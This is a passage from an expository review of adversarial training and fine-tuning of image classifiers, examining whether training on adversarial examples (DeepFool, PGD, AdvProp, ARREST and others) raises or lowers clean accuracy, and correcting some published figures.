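Intermediate similarity did best on both measures, but not in the same band. For clean accuracy the best band was 0.80 to 0.90, and it was the only one that improved on the base networks. For adversarial images it was 0.25 to 0.50, where clean accuracy had already suffered. (The adversarial errors are all lower than the best one in the main table, so they probably come from a different set of test images.)

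The poor result at the bottom is easy to understand, since a digit with a PASS below 0.25 may no longer look like its label. The increase in error at the top is more surprising. Perhaps a perturbation this small can change the answer only if the original digit was already close to the boundary. The top band would then contain unusually many ambiguous digits, and the comparison would not isolate the effect of perturbation size. Rozsa and colleagues give no image counts or spreads for the bands, so unequal amounts of training data could also explain some of the pattern.

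These bands don't carry over to other types of image. The face study's threshold of 0.95 would admit only images from the top band, which harmed accuracy on digits. But Rozsa and colleagues found that a sensible threshold varies with the type of image, and for photographs they kept only images with a PASS above 0.99.

### GoogLeNet and a misplaced factor of 100

The photographs came from ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. Rozsa and colleagues used a GoogLeNet that other researchers had trained and released. They chose 15 correctly classified images per class and from each image made one hot/cold example for each of the 20 most similar wrong classes. This gave 300,000 images, of which about 250,000 passed the similarity threshold. They mixed these with the ordinary training images, cropped to the centre, and fine-tuned for 500,000 iterations, or about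 25 epochs.

The fine-tuned network had a top-1 error of 30.552% and a top-5 error of 10.604%. Top-1 error is the ordinary error rate, while top-5 error counts an answer as wrong only if the true class is not among the five highest-scoring classes. The paper doesn't report the network's error before fine-tuning, but it does report the improvement per added image, which was 2.07e-4% for top-1 and 1.01e-4% for top-5.

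These figures can't be right. Multiplied by 250,000 images, they imply improvements of about 52 and 25 percentage points, and the original network would have been wrong on 82% of the images. BAIR/BVLC, the Berkeley group that released the network, reports error rates of 31.3% and 11.1% for it. Compared with those rates, the fine-tuned network's errors are about 0.75 and 0.50 points lower.

The true gains may be smaller still. OpenVINO's *googlenet-v1*, a documentation page for a GoogLeNet in the same software format, lists accuracies that correspond to errors of 31.072% and 10.856%. The gains relative to these errors are 0.52 and 0.25 points. Dividing them by 250,000 gives 2.08e-6 and 1.01e-6 points per image, almost exactly a hundredth of the published figures. The page doesn't list who trained the weights, but the match on both measures makes it very likely that Rozsa and colleagues started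 from these errors and converted to per cent twice.

Rozsa and colleagues made the same mistake in the figures they compare with. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014), the original GoogLeNet paper, reports that averaging the network's answers over 10 crops of each picture lowered top-5 error by 0.92 points, and that using 144 crops lowered it by 2.18. Rozsa and colleagues divided these gains by the number of crops times 1.2 million training images, but printed results 100 times too large. Both sets of figures are too large by the same factor, so the mistake doesn't change their ratio.

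These numbers don't support the claim that hard positives are more efficient than translated crops. In the GoogLeNet paper, the network classified crops of test images but wasn't trained on them, so there is no gain per added training image to compare.

The remaining improvement is about half a percentage point, from one run. That would be roughly 260 more correct answers on the 50,000 validation images, which is probably more than chance would produce. But the network also trained for 25 more epochs, and no run used the same schedule on ordinary images alone.

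### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, did include such a run. Their main aim was an accurate way to find the smallest perturbation that changes a network's answer, measured by its Euclidean length. For a linear classifier with output $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, there is an exact formula:

$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|^2} \, w.$$

DeepFool moves an image to the decision boundary by the shortest route. For a deep network, it replaces the network with a linear approximation at the current image, finds the nearest class boundary, steps to it, and repeats until the network's answer changes. This usually took fewer than three steps. It then multiplies the total change to the image by 1.02 to make sure the image crosses the boundary.

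They fine-tuned four networks for five epochs, at half the original learning rate, on perturbed training images only. They made the images once and reused them in every epoch. For comparison, they did the same with fast gradient sign images and with the original images.

| Network and data | Before | After, DeepFool images | After, fast gradient sign images | After, original images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
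| LeNet, MNIST | 1.0% | 0.8% | 4.4% | 1.0% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.7% | 1.5% | 4.9% | 1.7% |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 11.2% | 21.2% | 11.5% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 20.0% | 28.6% | 22.6% |

Fine-tuning on DeepFool images lowered the test error of all four networks. Three of the improvements amount to 20 or 30 images out of 10,000 and come from single runs, so each could be chance, though their all going the same way is mildly encouraging. The 2.6-point improvement for the LeNet on CIFAR-10 is much too large to be sampling error, but that network was the least accurate of the four and so had the most room to improve with almost any change in training.

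There is reason to doubt the control. After five more epochs on original images, the error rates of all four networks are the same as before to every printed digit. The networks may have converged so fully that nothing changed, or the column may just repeat the starting values. On CIFAR-10, where the error rates are 11.5% and 22.6%, one would expect five epochs at a substantial learning rate to change the first decimal place of at least one of them.

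Fine-tuning on fast gradient sign images badly damaged every network here, whereas in Rozsa and colleagues' experiment it had reduced the error from 0.937% to 0.790%. The results probably differ because the perturbations here were larger. Rozsa and colleagues searched for the smallest sufficient step for each digit separately. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used one step size for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them, which moved most images far past the decision boundary. For the LeNet on MNIST, these perturbations had on average the same Euclidean length as the image, while DeepFool's were a fifth as long.

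### How far past the boundary?

To test whether size was the cause, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiplied the DeepFool perturbations by 1, 2 and 3 and fine-tuned on each set. Fine-tuning on the magnified perturbations gave lower robustness, measured as the average length of the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer. They suggest that such perturbations can change a digit's true class, and show a 1 that comes to look like a 7 as the multiplier grows. Training on that image with the label "1" would teach the network a mistake. They do not report clean accuracy for the different multipliers.

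At first sight this contradicts the advice of Rozsa and colleagues to go beyond the minimal perturbation. The numbers don't conflict, however, because 1.05 is far from 2. In the linear classifier of the previous section, multiplying the minimal perturbation by $k$ changes a margin $m$ to $m(1-k)$. For an image with a margin of 2:

| Multiplier | New margin | Strength of pull |
|---|---|---|
| 1.02 (DeepFool) | −0.04 | 0.51 |
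| 1.05 (Rozsa and colleagues) | −0.1 | 0.52 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.88 |
| 3 | −4 | 0.98 |

On this estimate, the two recommended settings are practically the same because both put the image just across the boundary, while doubling the perturbation makes the network as confident of the wrong answer as it was of the right one. Rozsa and colleagues' results across similarity bands also indicate that heavily altered digits harm clean accuracy. Neither group fine-tuned on multipliers between 1.05 and 2, so the point at which the harm begins is unknown.

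The results for small perturbations are in tension. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argue that smaller perturbations are better, and fine-tuning on their near-minimal ones lowered the test error. In Rozsa and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on the band of images most similar to the originals raised it. These results would be compatible if that band contained mainly ambiguous digits, as suggested above, whereas DeepFool perturbed the whole training set. Testing clean accuracy after fine-tuning on the same digits at several perturbation sizes would settle this, but neither paper includes such an experiment.

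### A margin instead of a multiplier

*Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) controlled the distance past the boundary in another way. Its search uses the fact that common networks are piecewise linear. In some region around any image, the network behaves exactly like a linear model, so linear programming, a standard method, can find the nearest point in that region where the second-best class scores highest. Distance is measured by the largest change in any one pixel.

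They required the wrong class to outscore every other class by at least $\alpha = 3.0$ on MNIST, because pixel values are whole numbers and rounding a minimal perturbation often moves the image back to the correct side of the decision boundary. With two classes and logistic loss, the gradient with respect to the margin has magnitude 0.95 at a margin of −3, so these examples lie well beyond the boundary, closer to a DeepFool perturbation scaled by 2 than to one scaled by 1.05.

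As a baseline, they made adversarial examples with the older optimisation method of Szegedy and colleagues, which needed a much smaller $\alpha$ of 0.15. With larger values the method found far fewer examples, and smaller values improved robustness less. Even at 0.15, rounding spoiled 8.3% of the examples. The two sets of fine-tuning images thus differ in how they were made and in how confidently the network misclassified them, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences.

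For fine-tuning, they added the adversarial images to the ordinary training set and continued training at a lower learning rate. In some runs they did a second round with new adversarial examples made from the original images.

| Network | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST, before fine-tuning | 99.08% |
| Optimisation method, one round | 99.14% |
| Optimisation method, two rounds | 99.15% |
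| Linear programming, one round | 99.17% |
| Linear programming, two rounds | 99.23% |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10, before fine-tuning | 91.31% |
| Linear programming, one round | 90.35% |

After fine-tuning, the best LeNet classified 15 more MNIST digits correctly. Bastani and colleagues report no run on ordinary images alone and no spread across repeated runs, so again longer training or chance could explain much of the gain. The CIFAR-10 network lost almost one percentage point of accuracy, or 96 test images. They describe its accuracy as similar, but the loss is more than six times as large as the best gain on MNIST.

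Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had fine-tuned a network of the same design on the same data and raised its accuracy by 0.3 points. Their version started at 88.5% accuracy, nearly three points lower, and their perturbations stopped just past the decision boundary. Either difference could explain the opposite result. Bastani and colleagues mixed in ordinary images, but this was evidently not enough to prevent a drop in accuracy.

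Their paper also shows that judging robustness with the attack used for training can be misleading. They counted the test digits that had an adversarial example within 20 of the 255 brightness levels. After two rounds of fine-tuning the LeNet with the optimisation method, that method found such examples for 0.99% of digits, down from 1.32%. The linear programming search still found them for 6.97%, down only slightly from 7.15%. Fine-tuning with linear programming lowered both rates, to 1.12% under the optimisation method and 5.03% under linear programming.

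### Adversarial training from scratch

Goodfellow and colleagues reported the best-known accuracy gain from this period, but they trained their networks on MNIST from scratch instead of fine-tuning them. Their loss gave equal weight to each ordinary image and its fast gradient sign version, and they recomputed the perturbations throughout training. They used maxout networks, in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums, with dropout. Adversarial training lowered the test error from 0.94% to 0.84%.

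They then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted slightly and had an error of 1.14%. With it, the average over five runs was 0.782%, and the error on adversarial images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. So the adversarial images seem to have worked as a regulariser, something that restrains a network from fitting accidents of its training set, and they helped most where there was overfitting to restrain. (Training time may have contributed too. Ordinary validation error had levelled off, so the researchers let the error on adversarial validation images determine when to stop.)

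Rozsa and colleagues list the 0.782% beside their own results, but that figure came from a different network, training method and set of adversarial test images. They suggest that recomputing the perturbations has an advantage over using a fixed set, because the images change along with the network.

BANG increases the contribution of images with small gradients during ordinary training, without altering any images. The network already classifies most of these images correctly, so BANG isolates one of the effects that adversarial examples have in the linear calculation, a stronger pull from correctly classified images. Six LeNets trained from scratch with BANG had test errors between 0.68% and 0.89%, compared with 0.84% and 0.85% for regular training. The lowest error is as good as the result with hard positives, but it comes from a search over 169 combinations of settings with one network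 each, so some of the improvement is probably luck. Rozsa and colleagues also applied BANG to networks that had already finished regular training. They found the resulting robustness "not even comparable" to that of networks trained with BANG from scratch, but they give no figures and do not mention accuracy.

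## Why does accuracy often fall instead, and what limits the loss?

The accuracy gains on handwritten digits did not carry over to harder images. From 2017, many researchers trained networks on adversarial images throughout, with a method by Aleksander Madry and colleagues that aims to solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right].$$

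The inner problem is to find the perturbation within the limit $\epsilon$ that raises the loss most. The outer problem is to adjust the parameters so that even this loss is low. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual way to approximate the inner problem. It takes several small fast gradient sign steps and clips the result back to the limit after each one. Training with PGD is harsher than most of the early fine-tuning. DeepFool stopped just past the decision boundary, while PGD continues to raise the loss until it has taken all its steps, and training repeats the attack on the current network for every batch.

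*Adversarial Fine-tune with Dynamically Regulated Adversary* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) compares how much accuracy is lost through such training on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table includes TRADES, a variant that penalises differences between the network's outputs for an image and for its perturbed version. A higher weight on this penalty puts more emphasis on robustness.

| Training | MNIST, clean | MNIST, robust | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust |
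|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.3% | 0.3% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD images only | 99.2% | 95.6% | 87.3% | 47.0% |
| TRADES, weight 1 | 99.3% | 94.1% | 86.6% | 44.3% |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 99.3% | 96.0% | 81.2% | 53.5% |

Training for robustness barely lowered clean accuracy on MNIST, but lowered it by between 5.7 and 11.8 points on CIFAR-10. The size of the perturbations can't be the whole reason, because the limit was nearly ten times larger on MNIST (0.3 of the pixel range) than on CIFAR-10 (8/255). MNIST is a special case, though, because almost every pixel is close to black or white, so a network can learn to ignore quite large changes by thresholding.

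### Giving up useful but fragile features

In 2018, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable because robust classifiers have to rely on different features from accurate ones. In a small example of this kind, each image has one strong feature and 100 weak ones. The strong feature is +1 or −1 and agrees with the label for 95% of images. Each weak feature is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +0.3 or −0.3, with the same sign as the label.

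A single weak feature is nearly useless, but the average of all 100 has a standard deviation of 0.1, so its sign is right for 99.87% of images. An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 0.6 can move the mean of the weak features from 0.3 to −0.3, and their average is then right for only 0.13% of images. The strong feature keeps its sign, so a classifier that uses only this feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack. The robust classifier is therefore nearly five points less accurate on unattacked images. More training data wouldn't reduce this loss, because it results from the problem itself rather than from how the classifier is fitted.

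The relabelling experiments by Ilyas and colleagues are good evidence that real image sets contain such features, but they don't show how much of the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 occurs because the classifier stops using those features.

Tsipras and colleagues also found that adversarial training can raise clean accuracy when data are few. This fits the example, because a handful of images is too few to show which weak features are real. Ignoring them therefore loses little accuracy and keeps the network from fitting noise. With more images, ordinary training can learn to use the weak features.

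### Too few images to settle the function

Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues proposed instead that a both accurate and robust classifier exists, but that training on a finite number of images doesn't find it. Even correctly labeled perturbed images can then make the fitted function worse between the training images.

An invented example with two features shows how. The correct output is the first feature, $x_1$. The model is $a x_1 + b x_2$, so the right weights are $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. Fitting picks the smallest weights that match all the training examples. Among ordinary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are uncorrelated, with mean squares of 1 and 10. The original training set happens to contain only inputs where both features are zero.

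| Examples added to the training set | Fitted $a$ | Fitted $b$ | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Perturbed input (1, 1) with output 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.75 |
| Ordinary input (0, 1) with output 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the perturbed input to the training data nearly triples the error, even though its output is correct. This happens because the fit attributes the output to two features when only one affects it, and the irrelevant feature varies most in ordinary inputs. Adding one more ordinary example corrects the fit, and the same perturbed input then becomes useful.

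More data should remove the loss only if Raghunathan and colleagues' explanation is the correct one. Hou and colleagues cite two arguments in its favor. The first is Raghunathan and colleagues' own claim that the trade-off could disappear with unlimited data. The second comes from Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues, who measured the distances between images of different classes in several standard datasets and found them three to seven times larger than the usual perturbation limits. In principle, a function therefore exists that classifies all those images correctly even under attacks within those limits. This is a weak guarantee, however, because it may be impossible to learn such a function from the training half of the images.

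Adversarial training overfits. Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020), in *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, tracked a small network on CIFAR-10 and found that its robust accuracy on training images kept rising, while its clean and robust accuracy on test images peaked early and then fell. They also cite earlier work in which robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was more than 50 points higher on training images than on test images.

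Additional data do reduce the loss. *Adversarial Finetuning with Latent Representation Constraint to Mitigate Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2023) reports clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 95.37% for an ordinary network and 87.14% for standard adversarial training. With the same extra images, robust self-training, a method by Raghunathan and colleagues, reached 91.62%, and Suzuki and colleagues' own method reached 93.17%. The paper gives no figure for an ordinary network trained with the extra images, which would probably be more accurate than 95.37%. The remaining gap is therefore at least 2.2 points and likely larger, so these numbers don't rule out either explanation.

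### Two kinds of image, one set of statistics

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, suspected a more technical cause. Many image classifiers use batch normalisation, which rescales the activation $a$ of each unit to

$$\gamma \, \frac{a - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the activation over the current batch, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. At test time, running averages from training replace the batch values. This works well if all the images come from similar distributions, but adversarial images produce different activations from clean ones. Suppose a unit has a mean activation of 0 on clean images and 1 on adversarial images, with a standard deviation of 1 on each. In a batch with equal numbers of both, $\mu$ is 0.5 and $\sigma$ is about 1.12, so clean images have a mean of −0.45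 after normalisation. The later layers can learn to allow for this, but they then have to handle two distributions with one set of parameters.

Xie and colleagues first tested the idea by changing the training schedule. They trained EfficientNets, a family of networks numbered from B0 (the smallest) to B7, on ImageNet with PGD images that differed from the originals by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels. A B3 trained only on adversarial images had a clean accuracy of 78.2%, compared with 81.7% after ordinary training. They then trained on adversarial images for the first 175 epochs and on clean images for the rest of the run. This brought the B3 to within 0.2 points of ordinary training, so most of the loss was reversible. The larger B7 reached 84.8%, 0.3 points above ordinary training. Rozsa and colleagues' first remedy uses the opposite order, starting with clean images and ending with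 adversarial ones.

### AdvProp

Their main method, AdvProp, uses both kinds of image throughout training but gives each its own batch normalisation. The other layers are shared. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of clean images and attack the network with its auxiliary batch-normalisation layers switched in, to produce an adversarial version of each image.
2. Run the clean batch through the network with the main batch-normalisation layers.
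3. Run the adversarial batch through it with the auxiliary layers.
4. Add the two losses and update the parameters.

The auxiliary layers add 0.5% to the parameters of a B7 during training. After training, the network uses only the main layers to classify test images.

The next table compares the clean ImageNet accuracy of AdvProp with that of mixed training, which uses the same clean and adversarial images but only one set of batch-normalisation layers. The perturbation limit is 4/255 throughout.

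| Network | Ordinary training | Mixed training | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 73.5% | 77.1% |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3% | 77.9% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.3% | 76.2% | 77.1% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 81.7% | about 81.3% | 81.8% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% |

Separate statistics raise accuracy by 3.6 points on the ResNet-50, turning a large loss into a small gain. On the B7 they add only 0.1 points, because mixed training without them already beats ordinary training by 0.6 points. Xie and colleagues suggest that a powerful enough network can represent clean and adversarial images in much the same way. They tested this by classifying clean test images with the auxiliary layers in place of the main ones. Accuracy fell by 3.4 points on the B0 but by only 1.9 on the B7.

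Mismatched statistics therefore seem to explain much of the loss on ResNets, but they can't explain why the B7 gained accuracy. Size alone doesn't explain that either, since even the ResNet-200 lost accuracy with mixed training. Xie and colleagues say the architecture may also matter, and point out that earlier ImageNet studies, which always found a loss, used a limit of 16/255, four times theirs.

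The best limit depends on the size of the network. The B0 reached 77.6% with a limit of 1/255, but with 4/255 it was slightly worse than after ordinary training. Among limits up to 4/255, the B7 did best with 4/255, and 6/255 raised its accuracy slightly further, to 85.3%. With each network's best limit up to 4/255, accuracy rose by 0.2 to 0.4 points for B0 to B4 and by 0.6 to 0.7 points for B5 to B7. The larger B8 improved from 84.8% to 85.5%, the highest accuracy at the time for a network trained on ImageNet without extra data.

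Xie and colleagues chose the best of four limits on the same validation images that they used to report accuracy, and they don't report how much accuracy varied across repeated runs. The B3's gain of 0.2 points is about 100 images out of 50,000, so the choice of limit and chance could easily account for it. The B7's gain is more reliable, since all four limits gave it at least 85.0%. The comparison also gives AdvProp more computation. Each of its steps processes two batches and runs a gradient attack, which together take several times as much computation as an ordinary step.

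The improvements were larger on unusual images. On ImageNet-A, the collection of unmodified photographs that fool classifiers, AdvProp raised the B7's accuracy from 37.7% to 44.7%. On ImageNet pictures given the textures of paintings, accuracy rose from 21.8% to 26.6%.

These results are the best evidence that training on adversarial images can raise clean accuracy above that of an ordinary network, but Xie and colleagues trained every AdvProp network from scratch. Someone with a converged network could copy its batch-normalisation layers and fine-tune in the same way, but the experiments don't show whether a short run would produce the gain.

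### Making an ordinary network robust

Most work on adversarial fine-tuning of trained networks has aimed to improve robustness while limiting the loss of clean accuracy. Jeddi and colleagues wanted to avoid adversarial training from scratch, which takes about ten times as long as ordinary training. They attributed part of the overfitting to long stretches at a constant learning rate. In one test they fine-tuned the same network with six schedules that differed only in how many epochs passed before the learning rate halved. The longer the stretches, the better the network did on adversarial training images and the worse it did on test images, both clean and adversarial.

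The "slow start, fast decay" schedule lasts ten epochs. The learning rate starts low to preserve what the network learned from clean images, rises for a few epochs, and then falls quickly to prevent overfitting.

Suzuki and colleagues tried to preserve the network's internal representation instead, meaning the activations in the layer just before the final classification. Their method, ARREST, keeps a frozen copy of the ordinary network and fine-tunes a second copy for 20 epochs with the loss

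$$J(\theta, x + \delta, y) + \lambda \, d\big(h(x+\delta; \theta), \, h(x; \theta_0)\big).$$

Here $h$ is the representation, $\theta_0$ are the frozen parameters, and $d$ is a distance based on the angle between the two representations. The second term, with a weight $\lambda$ of 50, pulls the representation of each adversarial image towards the ordinary network's representation of the clean image. During the first ten epochs, if the representation of a clean image has drifted more than a set distance, the program replaces that image's adversarial perturbation with random noise of the same maximum size.

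| Method and data | Ordinary network, clean | Adversarial training from scratch, clean / robust | Fine-tuned, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow start, fast decay; CIFAR-10 | 95.01% | 87.25% / 45.84% | 88.15% / 51.7% |
| Slow start, fast decay; CIFAR-100 | 82% | 62% / 20.50% | 68.15% / 23.29% |
| Slow start, fast decay; ImageNet | 76.04% | 68.0% / 45.0% | 69.5% / 43.0% |
| ARREST, WideResNet; CIFAR-10 | 95.37% | 87.14% / 44.04% | 90.24% / 50.20% |
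| ARREST, ResNet-18; CIFAR-10 | 94.53% | 84.71% / 44.19% | 86.63% / 46.14% |

(The robust figures are not comparable between the two methods. Jeddi and colleagues tested with PGD, while Suzuki and colleagues used AutoAttack, a more reliable combination of four attacks. On CIFAR-10, Jeddi and colleagues also took the first two columns from a slightly different network.)

Both methods beat adversarial training from scratch on clean accuracy, but both remain well below the ordinary network. By Jeddi and colleagues' own figures, their method loses about 7 points on CIFAR-10, 14 on CIFAR-100 and 6.5 on ImageNet, although they conclude that it improves robustness without sacrificing performance on natural images. ARREST falls short of the ordinary network's accuracy by 5.1 points on the larger network and 7.9 on the ResNet-18, a gap that Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge.

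Suzuki and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to drift in the representation. They measured drift by the cosine similarity between the new and original representations of clean test images, which was 0.255 for adversarial training from scratch, 0.753 for plain adversarial fine-tuning and 0.901 for ARREST. The first figure is little evidence of drift, because two networks that start from different random parameters usually arrange their representations differently, however they are trained.

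Among the fine-tuned networks, drift and accuracy are only loosely related. Adding only the distance term to plain fine-tuning raised the similarity to 0.894 and clean accuracy from 87.54% to 88.52%. Adding only the noise safeguard left the similarity almost unchanged at 0.764 but raised accuracy more, to 88.94%. The safeguard may help simply because the network is trained on fewer adversarial images.

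### Putting clean accuracy first

Hou and colleagues asked how much robustness a network can gain without losing any clean accuracy. They fine-tuned all the layers of an ordinary trained network for 60 epochs. The first 50 epochs alternated between clean and adversarial images in equal numbers, while the limit on the perturbation shrank steadily from 2 to 0.5. The last 10 used only clean images.

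Their attack, the dynamically regulated adversary, changes each pixel value in proportion to its gradient, where PGD moves all of them by equal steps. It then restores all but the most influential ones. On CIFAR-10 they obtained these results:

| Network | Clean, before | Clean, after | Robust at 2/255, before and after | Robust at 8/255, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 93.1% | 92.4% | 44.1%, 60.4% | 5.8%, 8.5% |
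| ResNet-34 | 93.3% | 92.9% | 46.6%, 61.4% | 4.5%, 8.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.7% | 93.8% | 45.0%, 64.9% | 5.6%, 10.9% |
| ResNet-101 | 93.7% | 93.8% | 46.9%, 69.8% | 6.8%, 14.2% |

The two larger networks match the ordinary ones. Their gain of 0.1 points is ten test images, and Hou and colleagues report no repeated runs, so it is best treated as no change. The ordinary networks could also be more accurate, since Suzuki and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-18 reached 94.53%, 1.4 points more than the one here. Another 60 epochs on clean images might have raised the baseline, but Hou and colleagues did not test this. In exchange for keeping clean accuracy, the networks become substantially more robust only against weak attacks. At the usual limit of 8/255, every network still misclassifies at least 85% of the attacked images.

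Hou and colleagues think networks of this size lack the capacity to learn clean and adversarial features together. The larger networks lost less accuracy, which is consistent with the EfficientNet results.

Perturbing less influential pixels also lowered clean accuracy and barely improved robustness. In a separate set of runs with a ResNet-50, clean accuracy was 91.8% when the attack changed the most influential sixth of the pixel values, 90.4% when it changed half and 89.6% when it changed all of them, while robust accuracy at 8/255 rose only from 9.2% to 10.1%. All these runs ended well below the 93.8% in the table. Hou and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the shrinking limit and the final clean epochs in the main run are likely reasons.

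Zhao and Kronqvist (2024), in *A constrained optimization approach to improve robustness of neural networks*, wrote the demand for unchanged performance into the problem itself. They look for the parameters $w$ closest to the trained ones, $\hat{w}$, that classify a small set of stored adversarial images correctly without raising the loss $\ell$ on the ordinary training set:

$$\min_w \|w - \hat{w}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_y(\tilde{x}; w) \ge f_j(\tilde{x}; w) + \delta \;\; \text{for all } j \neq y, \qquad \ell(w) \le \ell(\hat{w}).$$

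$f_j(\tilde{x}; w)$ is the score of class $j$ for adversarial image $\tilde{x}$, and $\delta$ is a tiny positive number. Solving this problem exactly is infeasible, so they replace each condition with a linear approximation, solve the simpler problem, add new approximations at the solution, and repeat this up to 20 times. Along the way they collect candidate networks, including some whose parameters lie on the line between the old and new ones. They then pick one by a weighted sum of its loss on the training set and its errors on the adversarial images. The final network can therefore break the second condition slightly, and in most runs it did.

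The experiments used between 10 and 50 adversarial images, with three settings of the weight. On CIFAR-10, a small network with 82.79% clean accuracy ended between 81.24% and 83.16%, and only one of 15 runs improved it. On MNIST, five of 15 runs improved the smaller of two networks, by at most 0.11 points, and none improved the larger one. In total, six of 45 runs improved clean accuracy, all by amounts small enough to be chance. Clean accuracy stayed roughly level, while accuracy under PGD rose by up to 13 points on CIFAR-10 and about 60 on MNIST. The attack on CIFAR-10 was weak, with only three steps. Before fine-tuning, the network still classified 30.5% of the attacked images correctly, whereas a stronger attack reduces an ordinary network's accuracy to almost zero.

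As a baseline, Zhao and Kronqvist added 50 adversarial images to the normal training set. Clean accuracy rose by about 0.2 points on MNIST but fell by 7.3 on CIFAR-10. The adversarial images made up only 0.1% of the training data, so some other difference between the two training runs more likely caused the fall.

### From a robust network back towards accuracy

One can also start with a robust network and fine-tune it on clean images. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, do this in a single layer, chosen so that changes to it do little harm to robustness. For each layer $i$, with weights $\theta_i$, they estimate

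$$\max_{\|\Delta\theta_i\| \le 0.1 \|\theta_i\|} \; R(\theta + \Delta\theta_i) - R(\theta),$$

where $R$ is the loss on adversarial images. This is the most damage that a 10% change to the layer's weights can do. The differences between layers are enormous. In a ResNet-18 trained adversarially on CIFAR-10, the worst change to one layer lowered robust accuracy by 2.86 points, and the worst change to another lowered it by 53.03 points, nearly all there was.

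One method fine-tunes the least critical layer on clean images for ten epochs. It then interpolates between the old and new weights, choosing the point with the highest clean accuracy among those where robust accuracy has fallen by no more than 0.1 points.

The ResNet-18's clean accuracy rose from 81.46% to 83.44%, and its robust accuracy stayed at about 53.6%. Across three networks and three datasets, clean accuracy improved by 0.5 to 2.5 points over the robust starting network. The best CIFAR-10 network reached 87.89%, below the roughly 95% that the same design reaches after ordinary training.

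Part of the gain may come from how Zhu and colleagues selected the weights. They used the same test set to choose the starting network for its robust accuracy and the fine-tuned network for its clean accuracy. This favours the fine-tuned network on clean accuracy even if fine-tuning does nothing useful.

The choice of layer protects robustness but has little effect on clean accuracy. Fine-tuning all the layers of the ResNet-18 gave 83.56% clean accuracy, and fine-tuning only the most critical layer gave 83.36%. Robust accuracy fell by about one point in both cases. Surprisingly little clean accuracy came back even when every layer could change. By switching to clean images, Xie and colleagues recovered 3.3 of the 3.5 points that the EfficientNet-B3 had lost. However, their perturbation limit was half as large, and they switched during the main training run, while Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned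 a finished network at a low learning rate.

When Zhu and colleagues moved along the line from the old weights to the new ones, clean and robust accuracy both rose at first, with robust accuracy gaining about 0.3 points. They take this as evidence against Tsipras and colleagues' claim that accurate and robust classifiers need different features. The evidence is weak because the claim concerns the best possible classifier of each kind, and a network that can improve on both measures at once was not the best possible robust classifier.

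### Larger pretrained networks

A better starting network gives a better result. Jeddi and colleagues applied their schedule to a ResNet-50 that other researchers had trained with about a billion additional, loosely labelled images. After fine-tuning on ImageNet alone, it had a clean accuracy of 74.5% and a robust accuracy of 50.5%, compared with 69.5% and 43.0% for the standard ResNet-50. Jeddi and colleagues don't give the better network's clean accuracy before fine-tuning. The extra images had presumably raised it well above the 76% of an ordinary ResNet-50, so fine-tuning probably lowered it by more than 1.5 points.

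The robust networks in these experiments face attacks that change any pixel value by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or 2/255 on ImageNet. At those limits, none is as accurate on unaltered images as an ordinary network trained on the same data. Networks that match or beat the ordinary one either gain little robustness at the usual limit or, like AdvProp, have no reported robust accuracy. The ResNet-50 is also small compared with the image encoders now in common use, which learn from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. Larger networks and more data both reduced the loss of accuracy here, so it would probably be smaller for such encoders, but none of these experiments tests that.

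## Does it help to retrain on the network's own mistakes as they stand?

The face study's other two remedies alter the images that a network misclassifies, then train on the altered versions. A simpler option is to leave those images unaltered and give them more weight in training. This takes one pass through the training set to find the mistakes and no search for perturbations, so altering the images is justified only if it works better.

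### Giving mistakes more weight

Boosting is the best-known method of this kind. In AdaBoost, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire developed in the 1990s, one trains a simple classifier, increases the weight of the training examples it got wrong, trains another classifier on the reweighted examples, and so on. The final answer is a weighted vote. If a classifier's mistakes carry a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the total weight, AdaBoost multiplies the weight of each mistake by

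$$\frac{1 - \varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

and rescales all the weights to sum to 1. For a classifier that is wrong on 5% of equally weighted examples, the factor is 19, and the mistakes then carry exactly half the total weight.

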